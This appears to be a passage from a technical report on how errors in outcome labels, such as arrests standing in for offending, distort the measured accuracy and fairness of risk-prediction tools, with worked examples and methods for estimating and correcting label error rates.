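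A randomised trial in Philadelphia gives some idea of how often this happens. The city's probation department forecasts each probationer's risk with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports on 832 men whom the model had classed as high-risk, of whom 447 were assigned to intensive supervision and 385 to a much lighter regime. Within a year, prosecutors had charged 40.5% of the intensively supervised men and 41.6% of the others with a new offence. But significantly more of the intensively supervised men had absconded, faced a violation hearing or spent time in jail.

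The way the department records these outcomes explains part of the difference. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, the department's system marked a man as a possible absconder after he missed two scheduled contacts in a row, and violations included an unreported positive drug test. Men with more appointments and drug tests have more chances to fail. The supervision triggered by a tool's flags would therefore make the tool look more accurate if it were tested against violations or jail, but apparently not if it were tested against new charges. The trial cannot fully separate better detection from changed behaviour, because close supervision might deter some crimes and reveal others, and the two effects could cancel out in the number of new charges.

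### Four kinds of label error

Statisticians sort label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. With uniform error, every record has the same chance of being wrong. Outcome-dependent error occurs at different rates among people who had the event and people who did not, as when the police miss 30% of offenders but arrest nobody by mistake. With group-dependent error, a and b differ between groups. Case-dependent error varies with the facts of the individual case or with the flag, as in the supervision example.

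These errors move the figures in different directions when applied to the same 1,000 people. The AUC column is again calculated as if the tool gave only two scores.

| Error in the label | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Uniform: 10% of all labels wrong | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Outcome-dependent: 30% of events missed | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
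| Outcome-dependent: 5% of non-events recorded as events | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Case-dependent: 90% of flagged events recorded, 40% of the rest | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The following rules hold if the chance of a label error depends only on the true outcome. False records pull measured sensitivity down towards the false positive rate, and missed events push the measured false positive rate up towards sensitivity. Each type of error affects only one of these two measures. Measured precision equals a + (1 − a − b) × true precision, where a is the rate of false records and b the rate of missed events, so false records raise it and missed events lower it. The same formula converts the true event rate at any score into the recorded one, so a perfectly calibrated tool will look miscalibrated. Uniform error pulls precision towards 0.50, so the uniform-error row, where true precision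 is already 0.50, shows no change. With the same 10% error rate, a tool with a true precision of 0.20 would appear to have 0.26.

AUC moves towards 0.5, the value for guessing. Jain and colleagues prove that the distance between AUC and 0.5 shrinks by a factor that depends only on the label. In the uniform row, the distance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20, and it would shrink by the same proportion for any other tool tested on those labels. AUC therefore still ranks two tools in the right order, even though both figures are too low.

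Group-dependent error follows the same rules within each group, with that group's own a and b. Case-dependent error follows no general rule, and it is the only kind in the table that makes the tool's sensitivity and AUC look better than they are.

False records of an event do the most harm when the event is rare. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 radiology cases in which a language model extracts the labels from written reports. In one simulation, 1,000 patients have the disease, the diagnostic model is perfect, and the labeller finds every diseased patient but wrongly marks 10% of the healthy ones as diseased. That adds 900 false records to the 1,000 real ones, so the diagnostic model appears to find only 1,000 of 1,900 cases, or 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to an error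 rate of 5%, which would give 69%.) If 90% of patients have the disease, a labeller that misses 10% of them instead makes a perfect model's specificity appear to be 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated each test 5,000 times for a model with a true sensitivity of 95%. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labeller wrongly marked more than 5% of healthy patients as diseased, the measured sensitivity was below 95% in all 5,000 simulations.

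### Fairness gaps that appear and disappear

A fairness audit compares a tool's figures across groups, so any difference in label error between the groups affects the comparison. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who match the original table, so the tool works equally well for both. The police arrest every offender in group A and a random 70% of offenders in group B. The auditor will find precision of 0.50 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.24. The tool appears to flag harmless people more often in group B, although its true false positive rate is the same in both groups.

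The same mechanism can hide a real gap in sensitivity. Suppose the tool flags only 130 of group B's 200 offenders, a sensitivity of 0.65 against 0.80 in group A. The police still arrest every offender in group A, but in group B they arrest 90% of the flagged offenders and 40% of the others, which gives 117 and 28 arrests. Measured sensitivity in group B is then 117 in 145, or 0.81, against 0.80 in group A, and the tool seems to work equally well for both groups.

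Missed events can also hide a difference in precision. If group B had 300 offenders and the tool flagged 240 of them and 140 of the 700 non-offenders, the tool's true precision for that group would be 0.63. If the police missed 20% of the offenders at random, its measured precision would be 0.51, almost the same as group A's 0.50. Similarly, the health-cost algorithm passed its calibration check because groups with the same score had equal costs, although they were not equally ill.

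Unequal testing in hospitals makes label errors more common for some groups of patients than for others. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often give a negative label to every patient without a test result, which assumes that untested patients are healthy. If doctors test one group less often than equally sick patients in another, more of that group's illness will go unrecorded. Any gap between the groups in the tool's measured performance then reflects testing decisions as well as the tool's quality.

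In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) distinguish random label errors within a group from systematic ones. Earlier research on chest X-ray datasets found the most label errors among the oldest patients. If those errors are random, a model may diagnose old and young patients equally well and still score worse on the old when tested against the faulty labels. Systematic errors, such as underdiagnosis of women, cause the model to learn the wrong rule for the affected group.

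Label errors can distort a tool's measured performance more in one group than in another, even when the error rates are equal. Suppose 5% of non-events are wrongly recorded as events in two groups, and the tool performs equally well in both. Measured sensitivity is 0.70 in a group with 200 events per 1,000 people, as in the table above, but 0.51 in a group with 50 events per 1,000.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and recalculated how well calibrated the model was for the largest and smallest groups. The smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage in every dataset. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. They attribute the difference to group size,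 since a few flipped labels have a larger effect in a small group. Size alone should make the result more erratic without shifting its average, so differences between the groups in how common the event is probably contribute too.

Errors in the training labels can make the tool itself unfair. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used standard datasets and changed a share of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group's training records to negative. They then tested the models on unaltered labels and measured the gap in sensitivity between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

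| Dataset and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | How well the other inputs reveal the group (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| Adult income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| COMPAS reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Employment, white and other people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

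The last column explains much of the pattern. If a model can infer a person's group from the other inputs, it can learn from the faulty labels that positives are rare in that group and predict fewer positives for that group alone. If the inputs reveal little about group membership, the faulty labels lower sensitivity for everyone and the gap between groups grows less. Removing the sensitive attribute therefore gives little protection when the remaining inputs reveal it.

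Ceccon and colleagues also removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. In most datasets, this changed the gap much less than biased labels did. In six of eight comparisons, the average gap was no larger when the group was left out than when it was included with 20% of its positive labels changed. Many of those differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is a warning against adding badly labelled records and does not justify leaving people out. The starting gaps may also be wrong, because the experiment treats the original labels as correct.

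### Errors that the tool and the label share

When a tool and its label make the same mistake on the same case, the test counts the case as correct. For yes-or-no outcomes, the measured error rate therefore equals the tool's error rate, plus the label's error rate, minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. If more than half of the label's errors fall on cases that the tool also gets wrong, the tool looks more accurate than it is. In the supervision example, the label missed 40 offenders and the tool also missed 24 of them, so measured accuracy rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.81.

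Foody (2023) gives a starker example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 classifies 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The labels are wrong for 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

| | Truth | Label errors unrelated to the tool's | All label errors shared with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
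| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The two sets of labels are equally accurate, but one makes the classifier look worse than it is and the other makes it look better. The classifier actually misses 20 of 100 positive cases. It appears to miss 90 of 180 when the label errors are unrelated to its own, and 10 of 180 when it shares the label errors.

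Foody also tested a classifier that was right half the time against labels that were wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier also got all of those cases wrong. It would appear to be right 80% of the time, by the identity above.

A new test can look more accurate than it is when its errors are even partly correlated with those of the reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test finds only half of the infected patients and the new test finds 80%. The new test's measured sensitivity is 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4.

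Tools and labels often share errors because they share training data. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) studied software that outlines the bones and discs of the neck in MRI scans. Radiologists had reviewed and corrected the outlines for about 40% of the scans in the dataset. A model trained on those expert outlines produced the rest, which nobody reviewed. The researchers trained a model on both kinds of label and tested it on 76 scans with expert outlines. They then scored the same predictions against outlines from another model, trained only on expert-labelled scans that did not include the 76.

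The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the automated ones, which came from another model. Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so their outlines resembled each other more than either set resembled the experts'. The second score therefore mostly measures agreement between two similar models.

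The automated labels also changed the fairness result. Against the expert labels, none of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age. Against the automated labels, 11 did, all of them for age. The gap between age groups was smaller with the automated labels, at 0.6 points on a 100-point scale instead of 2.7, but scores within each group were only about a quarter as spread out, so the tests could detect a difference too small to matter to a patient. The study covers one hospital system and 76 test scans, and the researchers had to reconstruct the automated labels because the original labelling model was unavailable. The comparison is still sound because only the labels differed.

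Human review does not necessarily remove shared errors. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled transcripts with or without a language model's suggestions. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) likewise found that evaluating a model on labels people had reviewed while seeing its suggestions significantly inflated its measured performance. Evaluators should therefore ask who or what drafted the labels, and whether the reviewers saw a model's answer first.

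### When more inputs make a tool worse

When the label is a proxy, giving a model more inputs can make its predictions worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers commonly give a model every input they have because they assume that useful inputs improve predictions and useless ones do no harm.

Let Y\* be the target and Y the proxy, as before. X stands for the inputs that the developer will certainly use, and W for an extra input under consideration. (The paper calls it Z, which in this report means hidden information.) The small model predicts S = E[Y | X], the average proxy outcome among people with the same X. The full model predicts F = E[Y | X, W], which also takes account of W. Both learn from the proxy, and the theorem gives the difference between their average squared errors on the target:

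E[(F − Y\*)²] − E[(S − Y\*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, W)] − 2 E[Cov(F, Y\* | X)]

The first two terms on the right measure how much W helps to predict the proxy, and their difference is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the full model also have more of the target outcome. If they have the same amount or less, the right-hand side is positive and the full model is worse on the target, intuitively because W moves its predictions in the wrong direction.

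A corollary applies this to a single extra input, W, that enters the full model linearly. The developer should leave W out if, among people with the same X, its associations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs, or if it has no association with the target. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear case, W also does harm when the two associations have the same sign but the one with the target is less than half as strong as the one with the proxy.

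Suppose defendants with the same age and record live in two districts of equal size, one of which is heavily policed. In that district, 30% are arrested again, compared with 10% in the other.

| True reoffending rates in the two districts | Small model predicts | Full model predicts | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 30% and 10% | Small model |
| 25% and 15% | 20% and 20% | 30% and 10% | Neither |
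| 30% and 10% | 20% and 20% | 30% and 10% | Full model |

The full model predicts arrests better in every row, so the developer cannot tell from arrest data which row is true. The paper also proves that more inputs do help if the proxy differs from the target only by noise unrelated to the inputs.

#### The simulated arrest model

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation of neighbourhood policing. Each person has a level of criminal behaviour and a level of arrests in two periods. Policing in the neighbourhood raises arrests in both periods, and the parameter β sets how strongly neighbourhood is related to behaviour. The small model predicts later arrests from earlier arrests, and the full model also uses the neighbourhood.

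The full model predicted arrests better at every value of β, but the small model predicted behaviour better when β was small. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same record there. The full model correctly predicts that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but wrongly implies a greater risk of crime.

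The researchers set the other three parameters to 0.4. Solving the model's equations with these values shows that the sign condition holds only up to a β of about 0.09, but the small model still performs better up to about 0.38. The harm therefore extends well beyond the cases the sign condition identifies.

They then used 25,918 real felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The small model used age and number of past arrests, and the full model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They trained both on real rearrests. Nobody can observe who actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending with log-odds of −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2, plus ρ for people arrested in heavily policed areas. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest, the simulated chance of reoffending is 31% outside those areas and, if ρ is −0.5, 21% inside them.

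The small model had the higher AUC on simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the full model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The exercise shows how the choice of model depends on ρ, but not which value of ρ is right. A critic who believes that heavily policed areas have more crime, even among people with equal records, would reasonably keep the input.

#### The health case

The second case uses data on medical cost and need that Obermeyer and colleagues released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained both models to predict future cost. The full model had 150 inputs, including demographics, current health and past spending. The small model had 128, all about current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then ranked patients by each model's predictions and counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic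 diseases in the following year.

The small model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending strongly predicts future spending, so the full model gave places to patients who were likely to be expensive, and that group is disproportionately white. This evidence is stronger than the arrest simulation because the data contain a measure of need, though that measure is a proxy. The small model also dropped spending and demographics together, so the comparison does not show how much each omission contributed.

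### Why testing on the proxy picks the wrong model

Developers usually train several models and keep the one with the best held-out score. When the test uses a proxy, a model scores higher by matching the label, even where the label is wrong. This doesn't distort the ranking if the inputs carry no information about the errors, because no model can learn them. But if the errors vary with an input, such as district, a model that learns them scores higher without predicting the target any better.

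Suppose half of the 200 offenders live in a heavily policed district, where the police arrest 90% of them, and half live in a lightly policed one, where the police arrest 40%. Tool 1 flags 80 offenders in each district. Tool 2 flags all 100 in the heavily policed district and 50 in the other. Each tool also flags 160 people who commit no crime.

| | Tool 1, true | Tool 2, true | Tool 1, measured | Tool 2, measured |
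|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Tool 2 wins on all three measured figures and is better on none of the true ones.

Faulty test labels can also hide a real improvement. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store. Removing records with suspect labels from the training data never raised the AUC above its baseline of 0.7927, and removing the largest suspect group, about a third of the dataset, lowered it by 0.0232. Losing so much data probably harmed the model. But the test labels came from the same process and contained the same errors, so a model that had learned to avoid those errors would have scored lower. The AUC alone cannot separate the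 two effects.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot observe the target simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions, as the researchers did with ρ, and check whether the preferred model changes. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the risk, since these often add little to predictions of the target and can widen disparities. If the smaller model performs better on the simulated target across the range that experts in the field find plausible, its lower score on the proxy is not a reason to reject it.

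## Estimating a label's error rates and correcting the figures

The rules in the previous section convert a tool's true figures into its measured ones. An evaluator who knows the label's error rates can use the same rules to work back to the true figures. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in learning the error rates and checking that they hold for the people in the test.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

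In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for surveys that count cases of a disease with an imperfect screening test. Let π be the share of people who have the event and q the share with an event on record. The record captures a share 1 − b of the events and adds a share a of the non-events, so

q = (1 − b)π + a(1 − π) = a + (1 − a − b)π

and therefore

π = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

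In the first example of label error, the police arrested 150 of 200 offenders and 40 of 800 other defendants, so a is 0.05, b is 0.25 and q is 0.19. The formula gives (0.19 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 0.20, which is the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the raw share is right at only one event rate, a / (a + b), which is about 0.17 here. The raw share is too high when the event is rarer than that and too low when it is more common.

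The formula also works within any subgroup whose labels have these error rates, so an evaluator can apply it separately to flagged and unflagged people. If police arrest no innocent people and miss a random 30% of the offenders among the 1,000 defendants, then a = 0 and the correction is to divide by 0.70.

| | People | Arrests on record | Arrests ÷ 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 112 | 160 |
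| Not flagged | 680 | 28 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 200 |

The last column holds the true numbers of offenders. Sensitivity is 160 in 200, or 0.80. Precision is 160 in 320, or 0.50, compared with 0.35 when calculated from the arrest records. The other 160 flagged people are non-offenders, so the false positive rate is 160 in 800, or 0.20.

Label error multiplies AUC's distance from 0.5 by a different factor: the share of recorded events that are real, plus the share of recorded non-events that are real, minus 1. Here that is 1 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.93, so dividing the measured distance of 0.279 by 0.93 gives the true distance of 0.30.

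The formula recovers totals only. Of the 208 flagged defendants with no arrest, 48 offended, and the calculation cannot tell anyone which ones.

The correction can also produce impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar items in different reviewers' reports. On a calibration set, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so a, the false-positive rate, was 0.032. If the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, false positives alone could account for all of them, and the corrected rate is negative. The researchers set it to zero in such cases.

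*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model as the labeller to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of all recorded violations are false. Pinterest normally reports the raw figure. It corrects the figure for labelling errors when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company needs to detect.

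### When error rates differ between people

Suppose again that a flag brings closer supervision. The police arrest 144 of the 160 flagged offenders and 16 of the 40 unflagged ones. Overall they arrest 160 of 200, an average detection rate of 0.80. An evaluator might divide both rows by 0.80.

| | True | Measured | Corrected with 0.80 for everyone | Corrected with 0.90 for flagged, 0.40 for unflagged |
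|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Sensitivity stays at 0.90 because it is a ratio of two arrest counts, and dividing both by 0.80 changes nothing. Precision moves from too low to too high. The event rate comes out right, so an evaluator who checks only the total will believe that the correction worked. (If the flag changes what people do, and not only what the police notice, separate rates are not enough either; a later section deals with that case.)

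A pooled detection rate similarly distorts a fairness audit. In the earlier example, the police arrested every offender in group A and a random 70% in group B, so the tool appeared to have precision of 0.50 in A and 0.35 in B, although it was equally good for both. The average detection rate across the groups is 0.85. Dividing both figures by it gives 0.59 and 0.41, which widens the false gap from 0.15 to 0.18. To remove the gap, each group's figure must be divided by that group's own detection rate, which gives 0.50 for both.

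Separate rates can also correct the ranking of competing tools. In the example of the two policing districts, Tool 2 beat Tool 1 on arrests because it had learned where the police make them. Its 90 recorded hits in the heavily policed district and 20 in the other correspond to 90 / 0.90 + 20 / 0.40 = 150 offenders, a sensitivity of 0.75. Tool 1's 72 and 32 recorded hits correspond to 72 / 0.90 + 32 / 0.40 = 160 offenders, a higher sensitivity of 0.80.

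### Validation samples

The most direct way to estimate the rates is with a validation sample. The evaluator establishes the target outcome for some cases using a better, more expensive method and compares it with the label. The share of true events that have no record estimates b, and the share of non-events that have one estimates a. The UK Biobank blood tests were used this way to check recorded diagnoses, and any errors in the tests would carry over into a correction based on them.

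The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the population that the tool will score, with a known chance of selection for each person. Cases that happened to get a second look, such as disputed arrests, probably have unusual error rates. Dobi and colleagues select their validation posts with the same probability design as their main sample, because the labeller may err more on risky or widely seen posts and a test set chosen for convenience would miss this. The experts should see neither the label nor the tool's score.

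Stratifying by the tool's flag means setting in advance how many flagged and how many unflagged people to check. Suppose the court's file is much larger than 1,000 people but has the same proportions, and the budget covers 200 careful investigations. Sensitivity depends on the share of offenders among flagged people and among unflagged people, and the true shares are 0.50 and 0.059. If the sample overestimates the share among flagged people by 0.02, estimated sensitivity is 0.81. If it overestimates the share among unflagged people by 0.02, estimated sensitivity is about 0.75, because the unflagged group is larger and contains all the tool's misses. The best split for estimating sensitivity is therefore about 40 flagged and 160 unflagged people, which gives a standard error of 0.057, compared with 0.066 for an even split. An evaluator who mainly wants to estimate precision should check flagged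 people instead.

Stratifying the sample by group helps when a group is small. If a group makes up a tenth of the file, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 of its members and perhaps four offenders, far too few to estimate a miss rate. The evaluator can check more of the group's members and then give each a smaller weight in the overall figures.

The uncertainty of the rates has to carry through to the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for its variance:

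[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + π² b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − b)²

Here n is the number of people with only a label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-events and events in the validation sample. More labels shrink only the first term. With a = 0.05, b = 0.25, an event rate of 0.20 and 200 random validation cases, the standard error is at least 0.028 however many arrest records the court holds. Lee and colleagues suggest first checking about ten cases of each type, then dividing the remaining checks between the two types to make the interval as short as possible. This requires a way to find events before the experts have looked, which a court may not have. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled the same uncertainty with a simulation in which the researchers redrew their papers and calibration counts 10,000 times, recalculated the corrected rate each time and took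 the middle 95% of the results.

Validation needs fewer expert labels if the labellers' error rates carry over from one test to the next. Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, estimate each labeller's error rates from cases that experts checked in earlier rounds and reuse them when a new round has no expert labels. They argue that the rates describe the labeller and not the task. In their benchmark data, seven labellers' agreement with the experts ranged from under 40% to over 80%, and the mix of labellers changed between rounds, so under majority voting a change of labellers would have looked like a change in quality. The assumption that error rates carry over is plausible for people doing similar work under stable instructions, but much less so for police arrest rates after a change of policy.

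### Several imperfect measurements

When no better method exists, several faulty records of the same event can be enough to estimate each record's error rate, provided the errors are unrelated.

A simple version needs two records without false entries. Suppose the police arrest 140 of 200 offenders, and a victim-support service independently lists 100 of the 200. The lists share 70 names, so the police caught 70 of the 100 offenders on the other list. This suggests a detection rate of 0.70 and a total of 140 / 0.70 = 200 offenders. Now suppose that both lists tend to miss offences that nobody reports, and share 90 names. The estimated detection rate is then 0.90 and the estimated total about 156, and both records look more complete than they are.

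Statisticians call the missing condition conditional independence. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of an error in one measurement must be the same whether or not another measurement is wrong.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to allow for false records too, using two tests in two populations. In each population, the two results sort people into four cells whose shares add up to 1, which gives three independent numbers per population and six in total. There are also six unknowns: two event rates, and an a and a b for each test. The method works only if the event rates differ and each test has the same error rates in both populations. Two counties with different crime rates would meet the first requirement but fail the second if their police forces work differently.

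Latent class models extend the idea by treating the true outcome as a hidden class and estimating the event rate and error rates that best reproduce the observed pattern of results. Two solutions always fit the data equally well. One is the other with events and non-events swapped, and analysts choose between them by requiring a + b to be less than 1.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that three yes-or-no measurements supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, so the model will normally fit whether or not the errors are independent. A fourth measurement leaves six numbers over, which the analyst can use to test the independence assumption, though passing the test does not prove it. Their method weakens the assumption by requiring independence only among cases with the same true label and similar observed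 features, such as the length or difficulty of a text. They also advise choosing measurements whose errors have different causes.

#### Applications to bail and health care

Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, applied a model of this kind to 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. They treated the recommendation of the county's risk tool and the judge's decision to detain or release as two faulty measurements of whether a defendant would miss a hearing or reoffend. In the model, missed hearings, unemployment, drug abuse and violent arrests affect the true outcome, while race affects only the errors. The resulting risk scores had an AUC of 0.838 across all defendants and 0.668 on the recorded outcomes of those released. The tool's recommendation had an AUC of 0.496 among those released, no better than guessing.

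The higher figure deserves little weight because the test partly compares the model with itself. Detained defendants have no outcomes, so the researchers replaced every defendant's outcome with a probability from the same model that produced the risk scores. The lower figure also has a weakness, because judges chose whom to release. The model also assumes that recommendations and detentions are evidence of what defendants would have done, and that race has no association with the outcome once the four listed facts are known. One of its coefficients was 15.6 with a standard error of 182.6, a sign that the data could hardly determine it.

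Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, used the data on medical cost and need that Obermeyer and colleagues released. When the 2020 study adjusted a cost prediction for race, Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score. The study then modelled health as a hidden quantity underlying several records, including cost and chronic conditions, and the difference largely disappeared. This improves on using one poor proxy, but cost and diagnosed conditions share a source of error, because both depend on patients' contact with doctors. Agreement caused by that shared error will count as evidence about health in the model.

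### Anchor cases

An anchor is a person, or a kind of person, whose true risk the evaluator knows without consulting the label. At any given value of the inputs, the recorded risk equals a + (1 − a − b) × true risk, where a is the label's false-positive rate and b is its false-negative rate. The recorded risk is therefore a for people whose true risk is 0 and 1 − b for people whose true risk is 1. Someone who spent the whole follow-up period abroad cannot have committed a local burglary, so the share of such people with a local burglary arrest estimates a. The estimate applies to everyone else only if the police arrest innocent people who stayed in the country at the same rate.

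Real anchors of this kind are scarce, so evaluators often train a model on the labels and take its lowest predicted risk as a and its highest as 1 − b. This assumes that somebody in the data is certain to have the event, which is doubtful for crime. Suppose that the police miss 30% of offenders and that the riskiest defendants have a true risk of 0.80. Their recorded risk is 0.56, so the evaluator will conclude that b is 0.44 instead of 0.30. A recorded event rate of 0.14 will then be corrected to 0.14 / 0.56 = 0.25, when the true rate is 0.20. A model's highest and lowest predictions are also its least reliable, because few people receive them.

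An evaluator can also estimate the error rates from a known total. If 14% of defendants have an arrest on record and a confidential survey indicates that 20% of comparable defendants reoffend, then b must be 0.30, assuming that a is 0. If both a and b are unknown, the evaluator needs a second group with a different known rate of reoffending to supply the other equation.

### Training on faulty labels with a corrected loss

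Developers can also use a label's error rates to correct a model's training, which normally minimises the model's total loss on the labelled cases. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues showed how to build a loss whose average over the errors in the labels equals the ordinary loss on the true outcomes.

For one person and one prediction, let L₁ be the ordinary loss if the event happened and L₀ the loss if it did not. We want replacements, C₁ for a recorded event and C₀ for no record, that are right on average. When the event happened, the label shows it with probability 1 − b. When it did not, the label shows it with probability a. So we need

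(1 − b)C₁ + bC₀ = L₁
aC₁ + (1 − a)C₀ = L₀

Solving this pair of equations gives

C₁ = [(1 − a)L₁ − bL₀] / (1 − a − b)
C₀ = [(1 − b)L₀ − aL₁] / (1 − a − b)

In the simplest case a is 0, so C₀ = L₀ and C₁ = (L₁ − bL₀) / (1 − b). We can apply these formulas to the 1,000 defendants with b = 0.30, counting a loss of 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each right one.

| | People | Ordinary loss each | Corrected loss each | Corrected total |
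|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested | 112 | 0 | −0.43 | −48 |
| Flagged, not arrested | 208 | 1 | 1 | 208 |
| Not flagged, arrested | 28 | 1 | 1.43 | 40 |
| Not flagged, not arrested | 652 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss against the arrest records is 236. The corrected total is 200, which is the true number of errors, made up of 160 flagged non-offenders and 40 unflagged offenders. The negative losses for flagged people with an arrest offset the losses for flagged offenders whom the police never caught.

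A negative loss has no meaning for a single person and can cause problems in training. With the usual loss for probabilities, L₀ grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches 1. The corrected loss for a recorded event then falls without limit, so a flexible model can improve its score indefinitely by memorising recorded events. Developers therefore have to limit the model's flexibility or stop training early.

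The correction becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1. When a + b equals 1, events and non-events are equally likely to be recorded as events, so the label carries no information and the formula divides by zero. When a + b is just below 1, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies random variation. If a and b are both 0.45, each person contributes either 5.5 or −4.5 to the corrected count of errors. For a tool with a true error rate of 0.20, the corrected rate on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.16, compared with 0.013 with correct labels.

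Small mistakes in the error rates grow in the same way. With a true event rate of 0.20 and both error rates at 0.45, the recorded rate is 0.47. An evaluator who believes both error rates are 0.44 will calculate an event rate of 0.25, and one who believes they are 0.46 will calculate 0.125. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.25, mistakes of the same size shift the calculated event rate only to 0.21 or 0.19.

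### Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

An evaluator with a validation sample can correct a figure without estimating the label's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the share of events according to the cheap labels and adds the average of the expert label minus the cheap label in the validation sample. Suppose 14% of people in a large file have an arrest. In a random sample of 100 people, investigators find 21 offenders, and 15 of them, but no one else, have an arrest. The estimate is 0.14 + (0.21 − 0.15) = 0.20. The sample happened to contain slightly too many offenders and too many arrests, and the subtraction removed the shared excess.

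A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the cheap labels get. Its estimate is the expert share plus λ times a correction, which is the cheap-label share in the full file minus the cheap-label share in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap labels. The analyst picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method and proves that, in large samples, the original prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. The results below apply the paper's formulas to the first arrest example (a = 0.05, b = 0.25, event rate 0.20), with 200 randomly chosen cases checked by experts and an arrest file of unlimited size.

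| Method | Standard error of the event rate |
|---|---|
| Expert-checked cases alone | 0.028 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.028 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.021 |
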